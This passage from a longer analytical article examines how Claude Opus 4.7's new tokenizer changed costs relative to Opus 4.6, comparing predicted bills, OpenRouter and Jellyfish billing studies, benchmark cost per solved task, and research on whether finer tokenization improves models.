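The high end is close to the bill the new tokenizer would produce by itself. If every token count grew by a factor of 1.325, Ray's average for Claude Code content, the bill would be $8.81. The high end's 30 percent rise in output tokens is roughly what the same replies would produce under the new tokenizer, so it allows for almost no additional thinking.

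The low end is inconsistent about the length of replies. If the model still writes 1,500 tokens per turn and the same text now takes 1.325 times as many tokens, each reply contains about a quarter less text. But the history in the table grows by a third, as if replies were as long as before. If the history also reflected the shorter replies, the total would be about $7.03, an increase of only 6 percent.

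The table also leaves out most of the cache writes. As Anthropic describes automatic caching, each new request reads the earlier conversation from the cache and writes the latest reply and the user's new message to it. The table charges for such a write only once. Including all of them, and applying the ratio of 1.325 throughout, gives a corrected bill:

| Charge | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, same number of output tokens | Opus 4.7, same text |
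|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes, including user's messages | $1.03 | $1.12 | $1.36 |
| Cache reads | $3.34 | $3.67 | $4.42 |
| Output | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.98 |
| Total | $7.37 | $7.79 | $9.76 |
| Increase | | 6% | 32.5% |

The missing cache writes add about 72 cents to the Opus 4.6 bill but barely affect the percentages. The range is wide because the model's replies account for 82 percent of the Opus 4.6 bill in this session. The customer pays for each reply as output, then for writing it to the cache, and then for rereading it on every later turn. Real coding sessions also include file contents and command results, which would reduce that share and bring the low end of the range closer to the high end.

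The same reasoning applies to subscribers. In *Measuring Claude 4.7's tokenizer costs*, a Hacker News discussion of Ray's post, one commenter cited an analysis suggesting that cache reads don't count toward plan limits. Excluding them, the commenter estimated that usage rose by roughly 5 to 34 percent. The top of that range is close to Ray's, as expected when the other token classes grow by about the same ratio as cache reads.

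### What the calculations hold fixed

Another commenter in that discussion objected that Ray's calculation assumes Opus 4.7 takes the same steps and does the same amount of reasoning as Opus 4.6. The objection also applies to Willison's estimate. A real bill also depends on the input text, the number of turns, the length of the answers and the amount of thinking.

Input could get longer or shorter. Anthropic advises users to put their intent, constraints and file locations in the first message, which makes that message longer. An extra 1,000 tokens at the start of an 80-turn session cost less than 5 cents, including all the rereading. With fewer tool calls, Opus 4.7 may bring fewer files and search results into the conversation, which would lower the bill.

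The number of turns matters more, because the model rereads everything before it on each additional turn. In the corrected session with unchanged text, finishing in 65 turns instead of 80 would reduce the Opus 4.7 bill to $7.29, slightly below the $7.37 for Opus 4.6. About a fifth fewer turns would cancel a tokenizer increase of nearly a third, and extra turns would add to the bill just as quickly. Users disagreed about whether Opus 4.7 needed fewer turns or more. One Hacker News commenter reported that it got things right on the first attempt at least 20 to 30 percent more often, while another found that it went around in circles more on basic tasks.

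When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. If this happens at a fixed number of tokens, a ratio of 1.325 means that compaction happens after about three quarters as much text. Later turns then cost less because the model has less to reread, but the model has to write the summary and may lose details that the user needed.

Anthropic told users to expect shorter answers from Opus 4.7 to simple questions and longer ones for open-ended analysis. In Summerville's records, the median answer ranged from 62 percent shorter to 30 percent longer, depending on the length of the prompt. He measured length with a counting method that doesn't depend on Anthropic's tokenizer, so an answer that is 30 percent longer uses more than 30 percent more billed tokens. At a token ratio of 1.325, it would use about 72 percent more.

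More thinking raises the bill twice, first because the customer pays for it as output. A later version of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that Opus models from 4.5 onward keep earlier thinking in the conversation by default, so the customer pays for it again as input when the model rereads it. The cache's lifetime starts when the request does, so a long reply leaves less time to use it. If a reply takes four minutes, the user has about one minute to send the next message before a five-minute cache expires.

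The amount of thinking depends on the work. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 reasons more after each user message, which would raise the cost of a session like Ray's, with its 80 messages. But a Hacker News commenter cited results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showing that, with both models at max effort, its test suite cost $800 more for input with Opus 4.7 and $1,400 less for output. Anthropic's favorable result on its own coding evaluation also came from a model working alone from a single prompt, and the company cautioned that the result might not represent interactive coding.

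## Billing records of users who switched

Billing records show what users paid after switching, including the effect of any change in what the model read and wrote, whereas calculated bills assume the text stays the same. OpenRouter, the model marketplace, compared costs before and after users moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and found a rise of 12 to 27 percent on all but the shortest prompts. Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, which covers about 17,000 Claude Code users, put the average rise at 17 percent. Both results are below the increase of about a third that the tokenizer alone should have caused on coding text.

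### OpenRouter's neutral counter

Developers on OpenRouter can use many competing models through one interface. Lisk (2026), who used OpenRouter's weekly data to study competition between models, notes that these developers can compare prices directly and switch models with little technical effort. Lisk also notes that OpenRouter is only one part of the wider market. Opus traffic on OpenRouter is mostly programming, and coding agents account for most of the tokens.

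For the study, which OpenRouter published on 27 April, Summerville selected people who used Opus 4.6 more than any other model before Opus 4.7's release and Opus 4.7 more than any other afterward. His sample has over a million requests to the two models. He left out requests with images or files, so Opus 4.7's higher image resolution doesn't affect the results.

People rarely send the same text before and after a switch, so raw token counts from live traffic mix the tokenizer's effect with changes in the text. OpenRouter can separate them because it also counts every request with a method of its own, called QuadChars. Every four printable ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common symbols) make one OpenRouter token, and any other character is a token by itself. A thousand OpenRouter tokens of plain English are therefore always 4,000 characters, whichever model reads them. Summerville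 divided Anthropic's count by OpenRouter's for each prompt, took the median for each model, and compared the two medians. He then used OpenRouter tokens to measure the length of answers and the cost of text:

| Prompt size (OpenRouter tokens) | Rise in Claude tokens per OpenRouter token | Median answer, 4.6 | Median answer, 4.7 | Cost per million, 4.6 | Cost per million, 4.7 | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
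| Under 2,000 | 45% | 302 | 114 | $14.60 | $14.37 | −1.6% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 42% | 338 | 351 | $6.65 | $8.46 | +27.2% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 34% | 191 | 248 | $3.82 | $4.78 | +25.2% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 32% | 119 | 135 | $2.25 | $2.73 | +21.3% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 32% | 108 | 129 | $1.66 | $1.86 | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | 113 | 142 | $1.29 | $1.49 | +15.3% |

Above 10,000 tokens, the rise of 32 to 34 percent in OpenRouter's records is almost the same as the averages that Ray and Playcode got by counting identical coding text. The records also reflect the actual mix of text that OpenRouter's customers send. The figure could be slightly off if customers began sending a different kind of text to the new model.

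The 62 percent drop in answer length was for prompts under 2,000 tokens. For prompts over 10,000 tokens, answers became 13 to 30 percent longer, though the typical answer is still only a few hundred characters, about the length of an agent's request to open a file or run a command.

### Cost per amount of text

The last column of the table shows the change in cost per million OpenRouter tokens, which is a price for a fixed amount of text. It doesn't show how the cost of a request, a task or a month's work changed. If a user's prompts grew from 100,000 to 200,000 OpenRouter tokens at the switch, the price per million, at the averages in the table, would fall 10 percent, from $1.66 to $1.49, but the cost of each request would rise from 17 cents to 30 cents.

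For short prompts, the cost per million tokens can stay nearly flat even when each request gets much cheaper. At list prices and Summerville's ratios, an uncached prompt of 440 OpenRouter tokens with the median answer for each model costs 1.08 cents on Opus 4.6 and 0.82 cents on Opus 4.7, a saving of 24 percent. Yet the cost per million OpenRouter tokens, counting prompt and answer together, goes from $14.58 to $14.77, close to the measured $14.60 and $14.37. This is because the shorter answer reduces both the bill and the number of tokens the bill is divided by. Summerville doesn't say whether his divisor includes the answers. If it does, the cost of short requests fell by much more than the 1.6 percent he reports. If he divided by the prompt alone, they cost about the same as before.

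He also gives no average across all prompt sizes and doesn't say how many requests each size had. So the 12 to 27 percent that The Decoder quoted in May is the range across groups of prompts, not a margin of error around a typical bill.

### Did caching absorb the extra tokens?

Summerville says that costs rose less than token counts because of prompt caching. This explanation holds only if the cached share of tokens rose. His tables don't list that share, but readers can estimate it from them.

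Dividing the cost per OpenRouter token by the number of Claude tokens per OpenRouter token gives the average price of a Claude token. For prompts of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens on Opus 4.6, the average was $1.33 per million. Cache reads cost $0.50 per million and all other tokens cost at least $5, so cache reads must have made up at least about 82 percent of the tokens. Summerville separately reports the share of added tokens that came from the cache. If that share was higher than the cached share of the old tokens, the overall cached share rose.

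| Prompt size | Price per million Claude tokens, 4.6 | Price per million Claude tokens, 4.7 | Change | Cached share on 4.6, at least | Cached share of added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000–10,000 | $6.65 | $6.00 | −10% | unknown | 56% |
| 10,000–25,000 | $3.35 | $3.14 | −6% | 37% | 9% |
| 25,000–50,000 | $1.89 | $1.73 | −9% | 69% | 64% |
| 50,000–128,000 | $1.33 | $1.13 | −15% | 82% | 77% |
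| Over 128,000 | $0.99 | $0.86 | −13% | 89% | 93% |

The average price per token fell in every row, so users ended up with a cheaper mix of tokens. But for prompts of 10,000 to 128,000 tokens, the added tokens came from the cache less often than the old ones did, which should have raised the average price. The mismatch is largest for prompts of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, where only 9 percent of the added tokens came from the cache and the price still fell.

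Summerville's explanation fits only the longest prompts, and even there the effect seems too small to explain why costs rose by only 15 percent. If a ratio of 1.33 added 108,559 tokens, the average prompt had about 328,000 Claude tokens before the switch. Adding his 100,410 cached and 8,149 uncached tokens to a prompt that was 89 percent cached raises its cost by about 28 percent, compared with 33 percent from the tokenizer alone.

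Part of the mismatch may arise because the token ratios are medians while the costs and cache figures are averages. Changes in answer length may also contribute. A few very long answers can account for much of the spending on output but have little effect on the median, so if they became shorter, the average bill would fall even as the typical answer grew. At the old average price, a request with a prompt of 82,000 Claude tokens costs about 11 cents in total, of which a thousand output tokens account for 2.5 cents.

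The cached share may also have risen by more than the cache figures indicate, for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), the release notes for developers, dates automatic caching to 19 February, so some developers were probably still adopting it that spring. People trying out a new model may also send requests closer together, so that the five-minute cache expires less often. Opus 4.7's shorter minimum length for caching could also allow some of the shortest prompts in the table to be cached.

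### The same method on a price rise

A second OpenRouter study, *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026), can be used to check the first study's method. It selected users in the same way, but for the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI doubled its list prices when it replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in April, and the two models use the same family of tokenizer. If users had kept sending and receiving the same mix of text, and the cache discount hadn't changed, their costs should have risen by 100 percent. They rose by 49 to 92 percent, depending on prompt length.

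Summerville attributes the difference to shorter answers on prompts above 10,000 tokens, but his figures fit that only loosely. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the median answer grew 52 percent longer, yet costs rose only 69 percent. For prompts over 128,000 tokens, answers shortened the most, by 34 percent, and costs rose 85 percent.

Above 2,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 users thus paid 8 to 26 percent less for the same amount of text than the new prices would imply. Opus users paid 6 to 15 percent less than the new token counts would imply. The shortfall for GPT-5.5 can't be due to a new tokenizer. People who have just moved to a new model probably tend to send a cheaper mix of requests for a while. If so, some of the apparent saving on Opus would also have occurred without a tokenizer change.

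The GPT-5.5 comparison used data from the three days before that model's release and the four days after it. Summerville gives no dates for the Opus comparison, but he published it 11 days after Opus 4.7's release, so it can't cover much more than a week of Opus 4.7 use.

### Jellyfish's estimate for Claude Code

Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks the work and spending of engineering teams, studied the weekly usage costs of 17,331 users at 289 companies who had moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 in Claude Code. It used a statistical model to control for differences in the type and amount of work each developer did. Switching to Opus 4.7 was associated with an average cost increase of 17 percent. The increase was about 21 percent for light users (the bottom fifth by token consumption) and 15 percent for heavy users (the top fifth). The increase is still larger in dollars for heavy users.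 For example, 15 percent of a $1,000 bill is $150, while 21 percent of a $100 bill is $21.

Jellyfish hasn't published the variables in its model, the dates it compared or a margin of error. The variables matter most. If Jellyfish measured the amount of work in tokens, controlling for it would remove much of the effect Jellyfish was trying to estimate, because the new tokenizer raises the token count. If it measured work by finished code changes, the 17 percent would include any change in how efficiently Opus 4.7 works. Jellyfish also doesn't say whether its costs come from invoices or from token counts multiplied by list prices.

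The post describes 17 percent as less than half of what one would estimate from first principles. It is less than half of the post's opening figure of "as much as ~40%", but slightly more than half of the roughly 33 percent increase in tokens measured for coding work. Jellyfish's later report on the first half of 2026 still gives 40 percent as the extra cost of an identical workload, alongside the 15 and 21 percent for real users.

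### Why more thinking would mean a smaller rise

The increase was smaller for developers whose sessions contained more thinking. Jellyfish attributes this to input making up a smaller share of the bill when the model thinks more. That would reduce the percentage increase only if the tokenizer didn't change the number of thinking tokens. But the model uses the same vocabulary for thinking as for everything else, and Summerville found that output tokens rose as much as prompt tokens. If Opus 4.7 thought through a problem in the same words as Opus 4.6, the thinking would also cost about a third more.

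Output would also have to make up nearly half the bill for dilution to limit the increase to 17 percent, assuming input and cache tokens rose by 33 percent and output tokens didn't rise at all. In Jellyfish's own data on Claude Code, output accounts for about 16 percent of the bill, and cache reads and writes for 83 percent. With those shares, the bill would grow by about 28 percent. Output may have had a larger share in April, because cache reads began to outpace the other token types only late that month, but it probably wasn't half.

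Another explanation is the new default effort level. Developers whose sessions already contained a lot of thinking may have chosen a high setting before the switch, so moving to Opus 4.7 would have changed little for them. Those who had never changed the setting moved to xhigh automatically, so their costs would have risen more. Jellyfish's published results aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

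### What else changed around the switch

Claude Code was an unstable baseline that spring because its default effort level changed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. Comparing Opus 4.7 at xhigh with Opus 4.6 in March would therefore mix the effect of the new model with that of a two-step increase in effort. If the comparison used the second week of April instead, the increase would be one step.

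From 26 March to 10 April, a bug in Claude Code made some Opus 4.6 users pay too much. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code kept discarding earlier thinking, so each later request missed the cache. For these users, the overpayment would make the later switch to Opus 4.7 look cheaper than it was. From 16 to 20 April, Claude Code instructed the models to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, so the first days of Opus 4.7 use had less output than usual.

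Without Jellyfish's dates, nobody outside the company can tell which of these changes affected its estimate, or in which direction. OpenRouter's study has less of this problem because Anthropic says the changes did not affect the API that developers use to call its models, and the new default effort level applied only in Claude Code.

The users in both samples also chose to switch, and that choice could bias the results in either direction. Some probably saved their hardest problems for the new model, which would raise their costs regardless of the tokenizer. Others tried Opus 4.7, disliked the bill and went back. OpenRouter's sample would exclude them if Opus 4.6 remained their most-used model, leaving the people for whom the new model was more affordable.

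Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. OpenRouter sells access to Anthropic's models and their competitors', so it benefits when developers compare costs, but it has no obvious reason to want this figure high or low. Jellyfish sells a product for managing token costs, so it benefits if companies believe their bills are hard to predict. But its figure was well below the one circulating at the time, so it doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem to win customers.

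### Two individual records

Two smaller before-and-after records show much larger increases. *Opus 4.7 vs. 4.6 after 3 days of real coding*, by the developer agentseal, compares 8,020 calls to Opus 4.6 with 3,592 calls to Opus 4.7. Each call is one request to the model, and a single task can involve many. The average cost per call rose 65 percent, from 11.2 to 18.5 cents, and the average output per call rose from 372 to 800 tokens.

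agentseal blamed the longer output, but at $25 per million, the additional 428 tokens cost only 1.1 cents of the 7.3-cent increase. A token ratio of 1.33 applied to the whole call would account for about 3.7 cents, and output beyond what that ratio explains for another 0.8. The remaining 2.8 cents must come from input, perhaps because the conversations were longer or because more of the text had to be written to the cache.

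*The Real Opus 4.7 Tax Is Verbosity, Not Tokenization* (Bob, 2026) reported a similar rise for an autonomous agent running in Claude Code, from 17.3 to 28.0 cents per message (62 percent). The calculation used prices three times too high in every class, which inflates the dollar amounts but not the percentage. The comparison covers 1,453 sessions on Opus 4.6 and only 30 on Opus 4.7, all from about one day.

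Bob attributed roughly a third of the increase to the tokenizer and the rest to longer output, but the cost breakdown in the post doesn't support that split. Of the 10.7-cent rise, output contributed 3.5 cents, cache reads 5.1 and cache writes 2.1. Longer replies also add to cache writes, but even if they caused all of the increase in cache writes, output would account for only about half of the total. Cache reads grew by 34 percent, almost exactly what the tokenizer would produce. The reported 43-fold increase in output, from a median of 11 tokens per message to 476, is doubtful because 11 tokens is hardly enough for a single command.

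Rising averages for Claude Code as a whole are even less useful for judging the switch. Anthropic estimates that enterprise customers spend an average of around $13 per developer per active day. Briefs' *Anthropic Just Doubled Its Claude Code Cost Estimate To $13 A Day* (2026) reported that the previous estimate was $6. But Anthropic updated the estimate on 15 April, the day before it released Opus 4.7, so the new tokenizer can't explain the increase.

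### Measured and predicted bills

| Source | What the percentage describes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Willison, predicted | Cost of the model, from one system prompt | around 40% |
| Playcode, predicted | Whole bill, from counts of English and code | about 33% |
| Ray, predicted | One 80-turn session | 18–32% |
| Summerville, measured | Same amount of text, prompts over 2,000 tokens | 12–27% |
| Jellyfish, measured | Developer's weekly cost, adjusted for work | 17% |
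| agentseal, measured | One call | 65% |
| Bob, measured | One message | 62% |

Willison's estimate is higher than those of both large studies. Ray's range overlaps with OpenRouter's, but for different reasons. His low end assumes that output tokens don't increase, whereas for OpenRouter's users the typical answer was longer on most prompts, and they still paid less per token on average.

The results of the two large studies may be lower than the token ratio for different reasons. OpenRouter holds the amount of text constant, which rules out changes in the number of turns or session length, so only a cheaper mix of tokens can explain its result. That mix could come from more caching or less spending on long answers. Jellyfish compares weeks of work, so its figure can also fall if developers needed less text to do similar work. For example, each tool call that Opus 4.7 skips avoids a request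 in which the model would have reread the conversation.

Needing fewer requests for the same work could also explain part of the gap between Jellyfish's 17 percent and the 65 percent in agentseal's record. The developer's tool use fell 34 percent, from 2.77 to 1.83 calls per turn. If a request costs 65 percent more but a piece of work takes 30 percent fewer requests, the work costs only 16 percent more. agentseal's record doesn't show such a saving, since requests rose from about 1,000 to 1,200 a day, but it also doesn't show how much work the developer did on those days.

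Based on token counts, the $10,000 bill in Playcode's example would rise to about $13,300 after the switch. It would rise to $11,700 based on Jellyfish's average, and to between $11,200 and $12,700 based on OpenRouter's range for prompts over 2,000 tokens. These lower figures depend on changes in use that Jellyfish and OpenRouter observed but did not fully explain.

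## Cost per finished task and what the extra tokens bought

A customer who pays 17 percent more after switching, the average Jellyfish estimated for Claude Code users, can still pay less per solved task if the new model succeeds more often. The cost of a solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If an attempt costs $1.00 and half of all attempts succeed, a solved task costs $2.00. At $1.17 per attempt and a 60 percent success rate, it costs $1.95. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a paper on reasoning effort and price, mentions a similar published measure called Cost-of-Pass.

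Comparing Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on such a measure requires running both models on the same tasks and reporting the results and the costs. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis did this the day after Opus 4.7 was released. Anthropic and its early customers published many results but few costs.

### Anthropic's internal coding evaluation

Anthropic's release announcement includes a chart from an internal agentic coding test that plots the score against tokens used at each effort level. Anthropic calls the net effect favorable and says that "token usage across all effort levels is improved", even with the new tokenizer and the additional thinking.

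"Improved" could mean that Opus 4.7 used fewer tokens at every effort level, or that it scored higher for the tokens it used. Anthropic says the new model does better at low and medium effort, "sometimes with fewer tokens", which suggests that at other times it needs as many or more.

A task can also use fewer tokens and still cost more, and it's unclear from the caption which types of token the chart counts. Suppose a task on Opus 4.6 reads a million tokens from the cache and outputs 10,000, at a cost of 75 cents. If Opus 4.7 reads 900,000 tokens from the cache and outputs 15,000, it uses 9 percent fewer tokens but costs 82.5 cents, which is 10 percent more.

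According to the caption, the model worked autonomously from a single user prompt, so the results may not represent token use in interactive coding. This matters because Opus 4.7 reasons more after each user message. A developer who sends 20 messages during a task triggers that extra reasoning 20 times, compared with once in the evaluation. Anthropic therefore advises Claude Code users to batch their questions.

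Hex, a data analysis company and early customer, said that Opus 4.7 at low effort was roughly equivalent to Opus 4.6 at medium. If that holds for other work, customers satisfied with the old results could choose a lower setting and recover some of the tokenizer's added cost. Claude Code's new default, however, moved users to a higher setting. *The Price of Thinking* points out that leaving the effort setting blank means something different for each model, so a comparison of two models "at default" may compare different amounts of effort.

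### Gains on benchmarks

Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, gives scores on two versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. All Things How summarized the scores, and The Next Web (2026) reported the same figures. The other two results below come from the maker of the code editor Cursor and from XBOW, which sells automated security testing, both customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement.

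| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Rise in cost per attempt that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 87.6% | 8% |
| CursorBench | 58% | 70% | 21% |
| XBOW's test of visual acuity | 54.5% | 98.5% | 81% |

If each attempt cost 17 percent more, a solved SWE-bench Pro problem would cost about 3 percent less than with Opus 4.6. A solved SWE-bench Verified problem would cost 8 percent more, because Opus 4.6 already solved four out of five, leaving less room for improvement. If each attempt cost a third more, which is the increase the tokenizer alone would cause on coding text, a solved problem would cost 10 percent more on Pro and 23 percent more on Verified.

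The additional solutions can be much more expensive than the average one. If 100 problems from Verified cost $1.00 per attempt, an upgrade that raises costs by 17 percent adds $17 to the bill and yields about seven more solutions at $2.50 each, compared with an average of $1.24 under Opus 4.6. On Pro, the same $17 yields about 11 more solutions at $1.56 each, less than the old average of $1.87. Customers with hard problems thus had more to gain from the upgrade than those whose work Opus 4.6 could already do, who mostly got a larger bill.

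This arithmetic leaves out people's time. Half an hour of an engineer's time spent repairing a failed fix costs far more than 17 cents, so a small gain in reliability could justify a much larger increase in tokens.

Some SWE-bench problems may have been in the models' training data. Anthropic screened for signs of memorization and says Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds when the flagged problems are excluded. XBOW's result probably comes more from Opus 4.7's higher image resolution, which has its own cost, than from the tokenizer.

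Anthropic's announcement quotes 28 early testers, whose reported gains range from "up to 10% better in the best cases" at the app builder Bolt to three times as many production tasks solved on a test by the Japanese company Rakuten. Replit, which makes a coding platform, reported the same quality at lower cost, and Notion reported a 14 percent improvement with fewer tokens, but neither said how much it saved. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so the testimonials show that some companies benefited but not how common this was.

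According to All Things How, the system card also records notable regressions in retrieving information from long contexts. These could affect developers whose coding sessions run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, although Artificial Analysis found no change on a test of reasoning over long documents.

### What Artificial Analysis paid

Artificial Analysis runs a set of tests called the Intelligence Index on each major model and reports the total cost. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) compares the two Opus models at max effort. It gives the score, the total cost and the number of output tokens. The other figures in this table follow from the list prices:

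| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 53 | 57 | +4 points |
| Output tokens | 157 million | 102 million | −35% |
| Cost of output | $3,925 | $2,550 | −35% |
| Input tokens | 209 million | 371 million | +78% |
| Cost of input | $1,045 | $1,856 | +78% |
| Total cost | $4,970 | $4,406 | −11% |

Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 and cost $564 less. It used 35 percent fewer output tokens, and each token holds less text. At a token ratio of 1.33, it wrote about half as much text as Opus 4.6, including thinking.

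The 78 percent rise in input tokens has received less attention, and the tokenizer explains less than half of it. If the new tokenizer produces 1.33 times as many tokens for the same text, the model also read about a third more text, possibly because it took more turns in the tests that involve tools. Artificial Analysis doesn't report the number of turns.

The totals include no discount for cached input, so they are a poor guide to what a customer would pay. If 90 percent of the input had come from the cache and the rest had cost the ordinary price, the totals would have been about $4,120 and $2,900, a saving of 30 percent instead of 11. The saving would be larger because input grew while output shrank, and caching reduces input's share of the total.

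The index also has a very different mix of tokens from a coding agent, so a saving on the index doesn't imply a saving in Claude Code. Output accounted for 79 percent of Opus 4.6's cost on the index but only about 16 percent of Claude Code spending in Jellyfish's data. If a workload with Jellyfish's mix changed as the index did, with output tokens falling by 35 percent and everything else rising by 78 percent, the bill would grow by about 60 percent. Jellyfish measured an average rise of 17 percent, so the changes on the index evidently didn't carry over unaltered to everyday coding.

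Opus 4.7's reduction in output may also be smaller at the lower settings that most people use than at the max setting. Anthropic says that max is prone to overthinking and that Opus 4.7 overthinks less than its predecessor.

In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported much lower figures for Opus 4.6, also at max effort, with a cost of $2,486 and 58 million output tokens. In its April announcement, it gave about twice that cost for the same model and didn't explain the difference. Comparing April's figure for Opus 4.7 with February's for Opus 4.6 would give a cost increase of 77 percent. The April figures for both models are the better comparison because Artificial Analysis presents them as like for like.

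The four-point gain on the index combines uneven changes across tests. Opus 4.7 gained 5.3 points on a hard test of work in a computer terminal and 1.8 on graduate-level science questions, but lost 3.5 on a test of conversations with tool use. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered no more questions correctly than before, but it more often declined to answer, and its hallucination rate fell from 61 to 36 percent.

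Claude Opus 4.7's rating on office tasks from 44 occupations rose by 134 Elo points. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of that size means winning about 68 percent of direct comparisons. Customers who do this kind of work may benefit more than they would expect from the index score.

### The claim of 30 to 40 percent more per task

The Decoder's later article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* says that a task costs 30 to 40 percent more on Opus 4.7 than on its predecessor. The article gives no source, and no published test of finished tasks appears to support the figure. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.7 cost 11 percent less than its predecessor on the same set of tests.

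The range may come from the token counts published in April. The Decoder reported then that requests in Chambers' public tool used 37.4 percent more tokens and cost 37.4 percent more "per request", and Willison predicted that the model would cost around 40 percent more. Both figures are within or near the later range, but neither measures the cost of finishing a task. If The Decoder relied on them, it used the increase in cost for the same text as if it were the increase for the same work.

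The available evidence doesn't support the claim as a general statement about Opus 4.7, though it could be true of some customers. The individual records from agentseal and Bob show costs rising by more than 60 percent per call or message, and a customer whose tasks took nearly as many calls as before would have paid at least 30 percent more per task.

### Tunguz on smarter models and token use

The investor Tomasz Tunguz argued that Opus 4.7 broke a pattern in which smarter models used fewer tokens. His main example is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It cost 67 percent more per token than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model but used 76 percent fewer tokens for the same result, so a task that cost $1.00 on Sonnet cost $0.40 on Opus. He also reports that token use fell 25 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 74 percent with Google's Gemini 3, each compared with an earlier version. For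 Opus 4.7 he reports a 47 percent increase, and he concludes that the smarter model "became much more expensive".

The 47 percent figure doesn't belong in the same list as the Opus 4.5 figure, which measures how many tokens a model needs to reach an outcome. Ray was counting the tokens that the same text takes, and 47 percent was the highest result in his set, from one sample of technical documentation. On the Artificial Analysis index, which does measure the tokens needed for a set of tasks, Opus 4.7 used 35 percent fewer output tokens than its predecessor.

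On that index, the increase came one model earlier. In February, Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 4.6 used about twice as many output tokens as Opus 4.5 (58 million against 29 million). Opus 4.6 had the old tokenizer, so the new one can't have caused that increase.

Tunguz expects costs to follow a sawtooth, rising when models split text more finely and falling as they become more efficient. The index's rises and falls fit this loosely, though for a different reason. Anthropic's estimate that Opus 5.5 costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, with list prices only 20 percent lower, would also fit. Tunguz adds that "in every case, this means generating more tokens", but three of the four rows in his own table contradict this. Jellyfish took him to mean total consumption across the industry, which can rise even while each task takes fewer tokens.

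### Possible reasons for a finer tokenizer

Anthropic's public explanation for the new tokenizer is that it "improves how the model processes text", but the company doesn't say which tasks it improves or by how much. Outsiders have offered several explanations.

Tunguz compares the change to reading a contract word by word instead of skimming paragraphs. He says smaller tokens make the model attend more closely to the text, so it follows instructions more precisely and makes fewer coding mistakes. Ray's measurements, which he cites, provide little support for this. Ray tested 20 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark with instructions that a program can check. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 followed strict instructions five percentage points more reliably, which is a difference of one prompt out of 20.

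A difference of one prompt could easily be chance. If the models' true success rates were 85 and 90 percent, a tester would need to run nearly 700 prompts on each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Artificial Analysis found a gain of 5.5 points on IFBench, another test of instruction following, which makes a real improvement more believable. But that result reflects everything Anthropic changed in the model, including its training.

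Finer splitting could help with tasks that depend on spelling or exact symbols. A model that receives "strawberry" as one token doesn't directly see its letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this by giving existing models text in smaller pieces than usual, without retraining them. When they split the text into single characters, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B improved on three tasks:

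| Task | Usual tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Making up words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |

Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, also raised the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. The gain came from changing where the numbers were split, not from splitting them into more tokens.

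The code result is the most relevant to Opus, but these tasks were designed to depend on individual characters. On 20 ordinary benchmarks, finer splitting generally reduced performance, and smaller pieces reduced it more. With text split into single characters, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B kept about 91 percent of its usual performance and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B kept 62 percent. Those models had learned from larger pieces, so part of the loss probably came from unfamiliarity. Opus 4.7 shouldn't have that problem, because Anthropic trained it with its new vocabulary.

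Studies that train models from scratch avoid the problem. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) examined 159 models in three groups. One group has 14 models with the same basic design, training budget and starting point, but different tokenizers. Within each of the five languages tested, the best and worst models differed by 3.4 to 8.0 percentage points on average. On one analogy test, scores ranged from 36 to 82 percent. The tokenizer can therefore substantially affect what a model can do.

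The researchers then tested whether 27 published measures of a tokenizer, or a new one of their own, could predict which models would do better. None of them, including compression (how few tokens a text takes), did so consistently across languages, tasks and groups of models. Performance on spelling tasks was also only weakly related to performance on other tasks, which weakens the argument that better access to the letters makes a model better in general.

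Among the 14 models, those with larger vocabularies tended to score higher, the opposite of what Anthropic would want if it shrank its vocabulary to improve accuracy. But the link was statistically significant only for Italian, and larger vocabularies also increased the models' size, from 1.3 billion parameters to as many as 2.3 billion. Three models with vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens were scattered across the ranking.

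*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports a similar result for Arabic. The researchers trained a model with about a billion parameters using vocabularies of different sizes. Larger vocabularies generally needed fewer tokens per word, but accuracy didn't consistently rise. All of these models are far smaller than Opus, so the results may not carry over, but they suggest that splitting text more finely doesn't reliably improve or harm a model.

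Other explanations are guesses. One is that Anthropic removed near-duplicates from the vocabulary. A tokenizer may have separate tokens for "kill", "Kill" and "kill" with a space in front, and a model has to learn that they are related. The *ctok* reconstruction splits "hello" into "h" and "ello", which fits this guess because "Hello" could share "ello", but that is only one example.

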